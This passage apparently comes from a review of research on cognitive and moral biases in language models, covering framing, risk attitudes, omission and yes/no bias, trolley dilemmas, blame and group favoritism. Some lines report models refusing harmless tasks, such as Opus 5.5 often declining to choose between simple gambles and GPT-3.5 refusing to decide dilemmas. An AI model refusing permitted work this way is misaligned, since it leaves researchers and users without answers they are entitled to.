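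Knipper and colleagues had more success with prompts that broke the task into steps and asked for qualities such as objectivity and accuracy. Models avoided the bias in 47% of framing scenarios with the most basic prompts and in 56% with a list of steps. For availability, the habit of judging risks by how easily examples come to mind, the figure rose from 72% to 87%. But the same change made models more likely to blame a person's character for behavior that could have had another cause. The share of answers avoiding this error fell from 67% to 52%.

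### Repeating published experiments

Most of these tests cover a small set of well-known biases. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) tested more broadly in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, running 154 experiments from 50 randomly selected psychology and management journal articles on GPT-4. They used 1.5 times as many simulated participants as the original studies had human ones. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Computational Science* in August 2025, according to the researchers' business school (Tsinghua SEM, 2025).

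In the 2024 version, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the significant main effects, meaning that the result was again significant and in the same direction. It reproduced 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Experiments on socially sensitive topics such as race and ethics were less likely to replicate.

GPT-4's effect sizes matched the human ones poorly. They were 1.43 times as large on average, and only 19% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect size. GPT-4 also produced significant results for 72% of the effects that were not significant in people. Cui and colleagues note that some of these could be real effects too subtle for the human studies to detect, but many may be false positives.

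One likely reason for both problems is that runs of a single model vary less than people do. Standard effect sizes compare the gap between two groups with the spread within them. Suppose a change of wording moves answers by one point on a seven-point scale. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2, the effect is half a standard deviation. If the model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same shift is two standard deviations. Low variation can also let tiny shifts pass a significance test easily.

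Cui and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 had seen the articles, because it couldn't give specific details when they asked. But it could still have seen summaries of the findings, which a model could draw on without being able to recite.

The prompts also told GPT-4 to imagine being a person in an experiment, so the 76% measures how well it simulates people, which may differ from how it chooses for itself. Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested this kind of simulation in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*. They had 1,648 people make decisions in conversation with a chatbot, then asked models to predict each person's choice from the earlier dialogue and some demographic details. Participants showed framing effects and status quo bias, and a mentally demanding conversation beforehand strengthened some of these effects. Models from the GPT-4 family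 reproduced these patterns better than GPT-5 did.

When a model is asked to predict people's choices, a biased answer can be the correct one. GPT-4 models could predict people's preference for the status quo, but in Malberg and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's own choices leaned toward change. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can predict a human bias without sharing it.

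### Newer models and simple gambles

Bini and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. In later models, framing effects seem to depend heavily on whether the model reasons before answering.

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested six models that answered directly, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off. They used the disease problem and three similar ones about money, equipment and a wildfire, each worded both as gains and as losses. All six models chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points, compared with 50 points for Tversky and Kahneman's students. GPT-4.1 chose it every time under the gain wording and 38% of the time under the loss wording.

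In some runs, the models could first read short cards about each option, covering things such as cost, timing and reliability. With four cards, the gap between the two wordings shrank from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 but grew from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, which gave the models a reason to choose the safe option under either wording. The shrinking gaps therefore don't prove that information makes a model less sensitive to wording.

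Imperatrice and colleagues found a hidden framing effect in Jev, the decision model that writes no text. Jev nearly always chose the certain option, but the loss wording changed the probability it gave the gamble. That probability rose by 34 points in the original version of their problem and fell by 11 points in an edited version. The effect should not have reversed if Jev had a general tendency to take risks to avoid losses, so a learned response to the familiar problem fits the result better.

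Reasoning models appear less sensitive to framing. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models on risky choices. Chandramouli and Gernand summarize the results as showing that gain and loss wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models. Knipper and colleagues also found a difference. The reasoning model QwQ-32B avoided the framing bias 82% of the time, compared with 60% for Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size without reasoning training.

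Models have also become less cautious about risk. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between an even chance of winning 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15, and estimated the sure amount at which each model switched. An agent that cares only about the average payoff should switch at about 10. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, so it gave up some average payoff for certainty. GPT-5.1 switched at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral.

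Mikaelson and colleagues also reworded the question in 37 ways and separately added 31 irrelevant or uninformative details, such as that a financial adviser would review the answer. Most of these changes barely moved the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. They conclude that newer models are steadier because they more often just calculate the expected value. They still expect gain and loss wording to have some effect, but they did not study this fully.

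Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more cautious, and its switching point moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the offers together or one at a time. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose. More capable models are therefore not automatically neutral toward risk.

Loss aversion looks weak in recent models too. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it had a higher average payoff than the alternative, and at most 10% of the time when it had a lower one. Across all the models tested, estimates of the loss-aversion parameter λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means that losses and gains count equally. The models treated gains and losses differently when rating how outcomes would feel, but this difference did not carry over to their choices.

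Estimates of λ can be unreliable, however. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* fitted prospect theory to the choices of models and people, and estimated λ at 0.57 for a Gemini Pro model, 1,000 for GPT-5.1 and 66 for the human participants. Taken literally, a λ of 1,000 means that losing one dollar matters as much as gaining about a thousand. More likely, the choices in that experiment were not enough to estimate λ precisely.

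On simple gambles, most later models did not continue the move toward humanlike preferences that Bini and colleagues saw between 2023 and 2024. This makes their conjecture about preference tuning harder to defend, unless training in reasoning has since outweighed the effect of that tuning.

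## Omission bias and the tendency to answer no

If pretraining passes on human values, these should include a reluctance to cause harm. People are often more reluctant to cause harm by acting than to allow equal or greater harm by not acting, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reported that four language models showed this bias more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased a question, which people hardly did. The two tendencies are easy to confuse because "no" usually means not acting.

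### Doing harm and allowing it

Ritov and Baron studied omission bias in their 1990 article *Reluctance to Vaccinate* by asking people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some of the children who received it. People gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. A parent who only wants the child to survive should accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Many people set a much lower limit, and those who were reluctant accepted about 5 in 10,000 on average. They would rather leave the child with a higher risk of death than risk causing the death themselves. A year later, Spranca, Minsk and Baron found the same pattern in how people judge others. Many rated a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act, even when the person intended harm in both cases.

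Some philosophers think the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters in itself. Philippa Foot argued that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. Warren Quinn added that if others could harm you whenever this did more good overall, your body and life would not really belong to you. The distinction also fits common opinion about charity. Most people could save a stranger's life by giving away more money, but few think failing to do so is as bad as killing someone.

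James Rachels objected to the moral distinction between causing harm and allowing it with a story about two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other comes to do the same, finds the boy already drowning, and watches. The second man seems no better than the first. Defenders of the distinction reply that the story shows only that the distinction doesn't always matter. The vaccine case is harder for them, because the same child faces the risks of both the vaccine and the disease, and nobody is sacrificing one person for another.

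### Separating the two biases

A researcher can separate omission bias from a habit of saying "no" by varying both what counts as acting and which answer means acting. Two situations adapted from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* show how. In the first, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem, so helping means leaving the call. In the second, the call hasn't started and you are sitting with your roommate, so helping means staying where you are. The table shows how three imaginary respondents would answer two questions about each situation.

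| Situation | Question | Always helps | Never acts | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the call to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | Yes | No |
| With the roommate | Do you leave to join the call? | No | No | No |
| With the roommate | Do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |

No single question tells all three respondents apart, but the full set does.

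Real models mix a preference for inaction with a tendency to answer "no", so researchers compare average responses across both wordings. Suppose a model answers "no" to 90% of the questions about leaving and 40% of the questions about staying. It then chooses inaction 90% of the time under the first wording and 60% under the second. The average, 75%, measures its preference for inaction with the two answer words balanced. The 30-point gap is its yes–no bias. Asking only about leaving would have put the preference for inaction at 90%.

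### The three studies

In Study 1, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 problems to 285 people from a representative US sample. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that 13 of the problems were moral dilemmas and 9 were collective action problems, and that the models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Some prompts asked a model for advice, and others told it to answer as a participant would.

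The moral dilemmas set the greater good against a moral rule. Many of them came from a collection that Körner and Deutsch based on historical events. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, which uses the same collection, gives the example of whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. In most familiar dilemmas, the rule forbids an action, so a person who does nothing may be following the rule or may prefer not to act. Körner and Deutsch therefore included cases where the rule favors acting and the cost–benefit argument favors doing nothing.

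The models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people did. Dolan reports that this held whether or not the action broke a moral rule. Respect for rules can't be the whole explanation, because in some dilemmas following the rule required the model to act.

The collective action problems set self-interest against the good of a group, as in deciding whether to save water during a drought. The models were more altruistic than people overall, but according to figures from 404 Media, nearly all of the difference came from problems in which they could be altruistic by doing nothing. People made the altruistic choice about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also made it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it required none, as in staying in a job that you hate but that helps many people.

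Study 2, with 474 participants, reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings while the choice stayed the same. The models again preferred inaction, but most of them also leaned toward "no", so a change of wording could reverse their advice. People's answers were fairly stable across wordings. An earlier preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports 490 participants for this study and identifies GPT-4o as the only model that didn't lean toward "no".

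In Study 3, 491 people and the models answered everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. One concerned whether to help a roommate, and another whether to spend time with a partner or with friends. The models showed both biases again. Changing the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points, depending on the model.

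According to 404 Media, the two wordings in this study ask whether someone is in the wrong for doing something and whether they are in the wrong for not doing it. If the questions are taken literally, answering "no" to both would be consistent, because both choices might be acceptable. Questions like those about the roommate avoid this problem, since a person has to either leave or stay.

### What the lean toward "no" consists of

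Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that a format change as small as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgments. They concluded that earlier findings about such judgments could not be upheld. A tendency to answer "no" could similarly come from the word itself, its place in the prompt, or a preference for rejecting whatever the question proposes.

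In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these causes in ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly all of the 20 dilemmas came word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, in a separate call, whether it opposed that action. Half of the prompts listed "yes" first, and the other half listed "no" first.

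Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had the largest bias toward "no". When "yes" came first in the prompt, the model endorsed the cost–benefit option 91 percentage points less often when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". When "no" came first, the gap was 49 points. The average of the two gaps, 70 points, is the model's bias toward "no", and half the difference between them, 21 points, is its bias toward whichever word came last. These estimates use less than half of the planned comparisons because many of the model's answers didn't fit the required format. With reasoning switched on, the 91-point gap shrank by about 70 points.

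Not all newer models leaned toward "no". GPT-5.4 mini leaned toward "yes" by 19 points at its low reasoning setting and showed almost no lean with reasoning off. Opus 5 had only small biases of any kind at its maximum setting.

Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, looked nearly unbiased until Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varied which letter meant which. With reasoning off, Luna then favored the affirmative answer by 42 points, so it tended to approve when asked if it approved and to oppose when asked if it opposed. But when Huang reversed the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the preference fell to between 7 and 13 points and was no longer clearly different from zero. Even a careful measure of yes–no bias therefore depends on how the researcher reverses the question.

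The models still had fairly stable views. Huang also let them state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. A typical model's decisions correlated at 0.87 with its separate ratings of how acceptable each option was. A forced "yes" or "no" can hide such views, so inconsistent one-word answers don't prove that a model has no moral preferences.

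### Omission bias in later models

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measured omission bias, which Huang did not, in 13 models using 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and it lies badly injured by the road. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for you to decide whether they should. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and you must say whether you will stop them. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second, so no view about what is best for the deer explains both answers.

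The models answered "no" to both questions in between 6% and 55% of the pairs. In each of three model families, the larger model had a lower rate. The rate for Llama 3.1 fell from 49% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion. It was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Grok 4.3. These figures are higher than they would be for ordinary moral questions, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. Eight of the models averaged 30% on the chosen scenarios but 17% on a random sample from the full set.

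A more serious problem is that "no" always means not acting in this test, so the test can't separate omission bias from a preference for the word "no". A third question, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would help, because there "yes" means not acting. Sonnet 4.5's answers depend heavily on the wording. Huang found that the model had a very strong tendency to answer "no", but it answered "no" to both questions in fewer than a fifth of Lee and colleagues' pairs, so neither result describes its behavior in general.

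Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts meant to reduce the bias. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the average rate of double "no" from 30% to 14%, but double "yes", which is just as inconsistent, rose from 6% to 14%. Telling the model to imagine the opposite default before giving its final answer raised the rate of double "no" to 57%. This prompt had the model give a tentative answer first, and the researchers suggest that it may then have defended that answer. The ability to describe omission bias doesn't seem to prevent it either. Hills (2025) notes that ChatGPT-4o can explain the bias in detail and recognize it in its own outputs, but is unlikely to mention it in reply to an ordinary prompt.

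### Whether "amplified" is the right word

"Amplified" suggests that the models strengthened a human tendency. The word fits the answers to the moral dilemmas in Study 1, where people leaned toward inaction and the models leaned further. But a stronger lean in the answers needn't mean a stronger preference for inaction. If 60% of people choose inaction, a model that has simply learned to give the most common human answer will choose it 100% of the time.

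The word "amplify" fits the other results less well. In the collective action problems, people were about equally altruistic whether or not altruism required action, so there was no human effect to amplify. Always giving the majority's answer wouldn't produce the models' pattern in those problems either. Dolan reports that people showed neither bias in the everyday dilemmas of Study 3. The tendency to answer "no" was also largely specific to the models. Calling the omission bias in Study 1 "stronger than in people" describes it without implying that it has a human source.

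It is unclear whether the comparison still holds, because the four models that Cheung and colleagues compared with people are now old, and Lee and colleagues had no human participants. "Amplify" could also mean that biased advice makes people's own decisions more biased, but Maier told Dolan that the team had not studied how users react to the advice.

### Caution as a defense

The models' omission bias may partly be reasonable caution, especially when a prompt leaves out important facts. A chatbot can't check a user's story, and quitting a job or reporting a colleague on bad advice may be hard to undo. An adviser in that position has a reason to hesitate before recommending action, even if they would act in the user's place.

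Caution does not justify the yes–no bias. When a model advises leaving under one wording and staying under another, the facts and the risks are the same.

Caution about consequences also differs from a preference for inaction. Killing the deer can't be undone, so a cautious adviser might tell you not to have your friend do it. For the same reason, the adviser should tell you to stop a friend who is about to do it. A model that answers "no" to both questions isn't applying this caution consistently, because it advises you to let the friend take the irreversible step. Lee and colleagues give a medical example in which a model advises against arranging an operation but advises going ahead if the same operation is already scheduled for the same patient, which is dangerous if the operation is a mistake.

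If the models were cautious only because they were giving advice, the bias should have faded when they answered as participants, but Dolan reports that it appeared under different prompting methods. General caution also does not easily explain the results from Malberg and colleagues' management scenarios, in which models mostly preferred change to the current arrangement. The models may instead have learned a caution specific to moral questions after pretraining. Cheung and colleagues favor this kind of explanation because their fourth study compared versions of one model and linked both biases to the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

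## Trolley problems, blame and moral double standards

Besides generally preferring inaction, people judge a harm by how it came about, by whether someone intended it, and even by luck. Some of these distinctions are defensible, and others look inconsistent. A model that absorbed human values from text should make the same distinctions, as well as agree with people on easy cases.

### The switch and the footbridge

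In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading toward five people, and you can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people would pull the lever but not push the man, although either act would kill one person and save five.

One explanation, personal force, is that people object more to harm they cause with their own hands than to harm they cause through a device. Another is that the man's death is the means of stopping the trolley, while the death on the side track is only a side effect. That difference is morally important according to the doctrine of double effect, an old principle in moral philosophy. If the doctrine is right, people's answers are consistent. If the push alone explains their answers, they look more like a bias,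 since it is hard to see why dropping the man through a trapdoor with a lever would be any better. The two cases differ in both respects, so a model that answers them as people do could be responding to either difference, or it could have learned the usual verdicts from the large literature on these cases.

Early models did reproduce the difference. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, gave 60 scenarios from earlier psychology experiments to 30 people and to two GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. People and both models endorsed impersonal sacrifices, such as pulling the lever, more than personal ones, such as pushing the man. The gap was 0.7 standard deviations for people, 2.2 for davinci-002 and 12.1 for davinci-003. The last figure is so large mostly because davinci-003's answers varied little between runs. Neither model was more willing than people to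 sacrifice one person to save more, and davinci-003 was less willing in personal dilemmas. Despite the paper's date, these results describe early models that OpenAI has long since replaced.

### From utilitarian to nearly human

Some later models were more utilitarian. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave 41 dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They compared the models' choices with human answers from earlier experiments and from neal.fun, a website where visitors vote on absurd trolley problems, so the human answers don't represent any particular population. The models chose to sacrifice the smaller group in 64% of runs, compared with an average of 52% for people.

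Taken together, the three models showed the usual difference between the two classic cases, pulling the lever in 76% of runs and pushing the man in 21%. But GPT-4 always pulled the lever and consistently approved of a surgeon killing a healthy patient to save five others with her organs, which most people find abhorrent. In the surgeon case, GPT-3.5 declined to intervene in 93% of runs and o3-mini in 72%.

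The prompt may have influenced GPT-4's answer to the surgeon case. To make the answers comparable, Engel and colleagues added a condition to the end of the dilemmas that had no trolley, such as "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients." A model that gave this line a lot of weight could have treated the operation as another switch case.

The researchers mainly asked whether a model used in court could follow a legislature's moral principles instead of its own. In one prompt, they told the models that human dignity forbids weighing lives against each other. With this instruction, o3-mini's rate of utilitarian choices fell from 76% to 13%, but GPT-4's fell only from 79% to 70%. GPT-3.5 mostly refused to decide. The models also underestimated how often people put a moral rule ahead of the number of lives saved. This doesn't fully explain the models' choices, which were more utilitarian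 than the choices they predicted people would make.

The article's final 2026 version adds four models from other companies. Its abstract, which the economist Alvin Roth (2026) reprints in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human respondents. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo had a strong utilitarian bias and responded little to instructions about moral principles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded the most. Learning from human text therefore does not give every model a heavily utilitarian outlook.

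### Blame, consent and causes

Psychologists use trolley problems to study what people think someone should do. They also study how people judge what someone has already done, and models have often exaggerated the human pattern in those judgments. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight published studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*. These models are now several generations old, but few later studies cover so many kinds of judgment.

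In one of the eight, the chairman of a company approves a program to raise profits and says he doesn't care that it will also harm the environment. In a second version, he doesn't care that it will help the environment. Asked whether he caused the side effect intentionally, 82% of people answered yes for the harm but only 23% for the help, although his attitude was the same in both. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro answered yes every time for the harm and no every time for the help.

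GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 also exaggerated hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a risky act as more dangerous and more negligent when it happens to end badly than when it ends well. Their effects ranged from 1.4 to 6.0 standard deviations, while the largest effect among people was 0.83. People largely correct this bias on questions of risk and negligence when they see both outcomes side by side. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro corrected it completely, Claude 2.1 corrected it only partly, and most of Llama 2's effects grew.

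On deception and on breaking rules, GPT-4's average answers correlated with people's at 0.96 and 0.92. Two other studies found differences that such high correlations could hide:

- **Consent.** People judged consent to be at least as valid when a capable adult agreed without thinking it through as when the adult had reflected carefully. The three models with enough usable answers judged the unreflective consent to be less valid. Their answers are closer to what most philosophers and lawyers would say.
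- **Causation.** Billy and Suzy enter a room and set off a motion detector, although Billy had orders to stay away. If it takes two people to set it off, both people and models see Billy as more of a cause than if he had been allowed in. If one person is enough, people see the disobedient Billy as less of a cause, presumably because Suzy would have set it off anyway. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro still saw him as more of one.

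The causation result suggests that GPT-4 and Gemini Pro had learned the link between wrongdoing and blame, but not how people's judgments also depend on what would have happened otherwise. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 leaned in the same direction as people on this question, although GPT-4 matched people best overall.

### What the Moral Machine comparisons measured

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The scenarios vary features such as the age, sex and number of potential victims. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) had 52 models answer between 5,000 and 50,000 such scenarios each.

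The study measures each preference by its average marginal component effect, which is the change in the probability of sparing a group when one feature changes, averaged over everything else in the scenario. If a model choosing between people and pets spares the people 80% of the time and the pets 20%, its preference for people is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is also the human figure. A value of zero means the feature makes no difference, and a negative value means the preference is reversed.

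| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | above 0.7 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Fit people over unfit people | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | about −0.5 | −0.3 |

Like people, nearly all the models favored saving humans and saving more lives, often more strongly than people do. Larger open models were closer to human preferences overall. On other features, preferences differed between companies and even between versions of the same model. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favored passengers (−0.7), and a later one favored pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 strongly favored people who were obeying the law, but versions from a few months later hardly distinguished them from people breaking it.

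The preference for unfit people reverses a human prejudice. A model that had only copied people's choices would favor fit people. Later training against discrimination could have caused this reversal, although this experiment can't show whether it did.

These numbers may not measure preferences at all. Oh and Demberg repeated a study by Takemoto, which used the same type of scenario and the same prompts. With the original wording, Llama 2 7B appeared to favor men, elderly people, passengers and people crossing illegally. Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost every preference, and the model then nearly always either chose "(B)" or gave no usable answer. When the researchers kept the original labels but put "Case 2" first, the model strongly favored "Case 1" regardless of its content.

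A habit like this can look like a moral preference if the scenarios are unbalanced. Suppose the option that spares the younger group is labelled "Case 1" in 60% of scenarios. A model that always answers "Case 1" will spare the young 60% of the time and the old 40%. Its measured preference for the young will be 0.2, although age had no effect on its answers. Oh and Demberg found this kind of imbalance in the earlier study's scenarios. With balanced scenarios, some models had no significant preference on several features, and small changes to the prompt could still shift the preferences of every model they tested. When there was no real dilemma, the models were accurate across prompts.

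The comparison of 52 models used the earlier study's method and prompts, so it probably shares some of these problems. A habit of favoring one label is unlikely to produce a value above 0.9 for saving people over pets, unless the people were nearly always under that label. The moderate values are much less certain, and a new version of a model could appear to change its morals just because it favors a different label.

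### Condemning others for using a base rate

A double standard is another kind of inconsistency, in which people apply a rule to others but not to themselves. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, studied a case where people use a base rate in their own estimates and then condemn someone else for using one. They ran five experiments on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 48 conditions and over 5,000 trials, and compared the results with human data that Banaji and two colleagues published in 2019.

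The most important experiment puts both halves of the double standard into one conversation:

1. The model reads that a man and a woman work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. It estimates the chance that the man is the pilot.
2. It learns that the man recently spoke to air traffic control, and updates its estimate. In other runs, it was the woman who did.
3. It estimates what share of pilots and what share of flight attendants speak to air traffic control. In some runs, this step comes first.
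4. After some unrelated trivia questions, it reads that a man and a woman both performed surgery. "Person X" says that the man is more likely to be a doctor than the woman. The model rates this statement from 1 to 7 for how fair, just, accurate and intelligent it is.

Both models first answered that the man was more likely to be the pilot, then updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Their later answers condemned Person X. People's median ratings of the statement were between 3 and 4, where 4 is neutral. On all four scales, GPT-4o's median was 2 and Claude's was 1. Claude gave the lowest possible score for fairness and justice in every run.

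One objection is that Person X might be speaking from prejudice, which would make disapproval reasonable. Vitali and Banaji reply that the models had just made the same kind of judgment themselves, but whether they had depends on the numbers the models gave.

Suppose you think there is a 70% chance that the man is the doctor and the woman a nurse, and that 30% of doctors but only 3% of nurses perform surgery. A doctor is then ten times as likely as a nurse to perform surgery. If the man operated, the odds that he is the doctor are (70/30) × 10, or about 23 to 1, a probability of 96%. If the woman operated, the odds that she is the doctor are (30/70) × 10, or about 4 to 1, a probability of 81%, so Person X has a point if your estimates are right.

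Now suppose you think nurses never perform surgery. Anyone who operated must be a doctor, so both probabilities are 100% and Person X is wrong. The models nearly always took this view. In a separate experiment about doctors and nurses, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero in at least 99% of trials, while people's estimates allowed for some nurses who do. The models were almost as absolute about flight attendants and air traffic control.

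The evidence of a double standard is therefore weaker for the models than for people. The models rated Person X's statement as inaccurate, which follows from their own estimates, although they were not perfectly consistent because their updated probabilities often fell short of 100%. The estimates can't explain why the moral ratings were so severe, since a small mistake about probability would not normally deserve the lowest possible score for fairness.

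Vitali and Banaji say the effect is stronger in the models than in people, but this varies between their experiments. When they judged Person X without first making their own estimates, people gave a median rating of 1.75, slightly harsher than GPT-4o's 2.00 but milder than Claude's 1.00. People also condemned Person X less when the statement was about butchers or firefighters, and not significantly when it was about construction workers, while the models were harsh about all three occupations. When told to divide money, Claude gave nothing to a Person X who said the man was more likely to be a doctor and 15 cents to one who said the man and woman were equally likely. GPT-4o gave the two almost the same amount. People in the original study gave less to the Person X who said the man was more likely to be a doctor.

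The models seem to have applied a general rule against gender stereotypes, whereas people's reactions depended on the job. Similarly, in the disobedient Billy case, GPT-4 condemned the right person but missed a condition that affects human judgment.

### Which patterns recur

The human inconsistencies that recur across models are mostly ones that a clear majority of people share, such as calling a harmful side effect intentional. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they compared models with people on 1,618 real-life dilemmas, each with a range of human judgments. Models matched people only where people largely agreed, and the match became much worse as disagreement grew. As with omission bias, an effect that is stronger in a model than in people may only mean that the model nearly always gives the majority's answer.

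The balance between rules and outcomes depends much more on the developer. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a benchmark of requests that raise ethical problems, such as a doctor trying to get around a study's protocol to enroll a minor. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would break a moral rule. Recent Claude models were the most rule-bound in the benchmark, and xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most focused on outcomes among the leading models. Three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, scored the responses. Refusing a request is also different from judging a dilemma. Still, following rules more strictly could help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people in Engel and colleagues' dilemmas. People are less utilitarian than most of the other models in that study, so a stricter model would give answers closer to theirs even if it reached them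 differently.

A single label such as "utilitarian" can also hide how much a model's answers depend on the case. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave 12 scenarios to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, and both models switched between following rules and maximizing good outcomes, as people also do. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested more directly whether models respond to context as people do. They added details known to sway people, such as an emotional element or a relationship with someone involved. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break a moral rule, but the details that affected them most differed from those that affected people most.

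## Favoring one's own group

People also tend to judge members of their own group more favorably than outsiders. This in-group favoritism is convenient to study in models because even arbitrary groupings can trigger it in people. An experimenter can invent two groups, give them meaningless names and test for favoritism.

### The minimal-group experiment

In 1971, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and three colleagues published experiments on schoolboys. In one, they told the boys that they had been grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided points, worth small sums of money, between two other boys. He knew only their code numbers and groups, and he could not give anything to himself. The boys tended to favor their own group, and some gave it fewer points than they could have in order to keep it ahead. For example, a boy might give 7 points to a member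 of his own group and 1 to a member of the other when he could have given them 19 and 25.

Social identity theory, which Tajfel developed with John Turner, explains this favoritism by self-image. It holds that people see themselves partly as members of groups, so they want their groups to compare well with others. Turner added that a group affects behavior only when the situation brings it to mind. Other psychologists think the favoritism can be explained without self-image. Toshio Yamagishi argued that people favor members of their group because they expect those members to return the favor.

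A model might behave as if either explanation were true of it, or it might only have learned how people write about groups.

### "We are" and "They are"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, looked for the bias in how models complete sentences. They collected 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are" from each model, and had another model classify each one as positive, neutral or negative. They called it in-group solidarity if the "We are" sentences were more often positive, and out-group hostility if the "They are" sentences were more often negative.

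Across 56 models, "We are" sentences had 93% higher odds of being positive than "They are" sentences, which had 115% higher odds of being negative. Differences in odds can sound larger than the corresponding differences in the share of sentences. For example, if 40% of a model's "They are" sentences are positive, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Odds 93% higher are 1.29, so 56% of its "We are" sentences would be positive, a difference of 16 percentage points.

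The published article covers 77 models, but these two figures still come from the 56 that could continue the bare words "We are" or "They are". Most of the 56 were pretrained models. In the preprint, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported corresponding figures of 68% and 69% for human-written web text, and the published version changes the second to 70%. Forty-four of the models did not differ significantly from the human average on in-group solidarity, and 42 did not differ significantly on out-group hostility.

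The sentences need not express loyalty to anyone. "They" can refer to shoes or bacteria, and a web page that begins "We are" is often advertising a business. One example, written by GPT-2, starts "We are a group of talented young people", which could come from a company's website. A model that had only learned how such sentences usually continue would get a humanlike score. In *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on the study, Savcisens (2025) also traces the bias to the training text.

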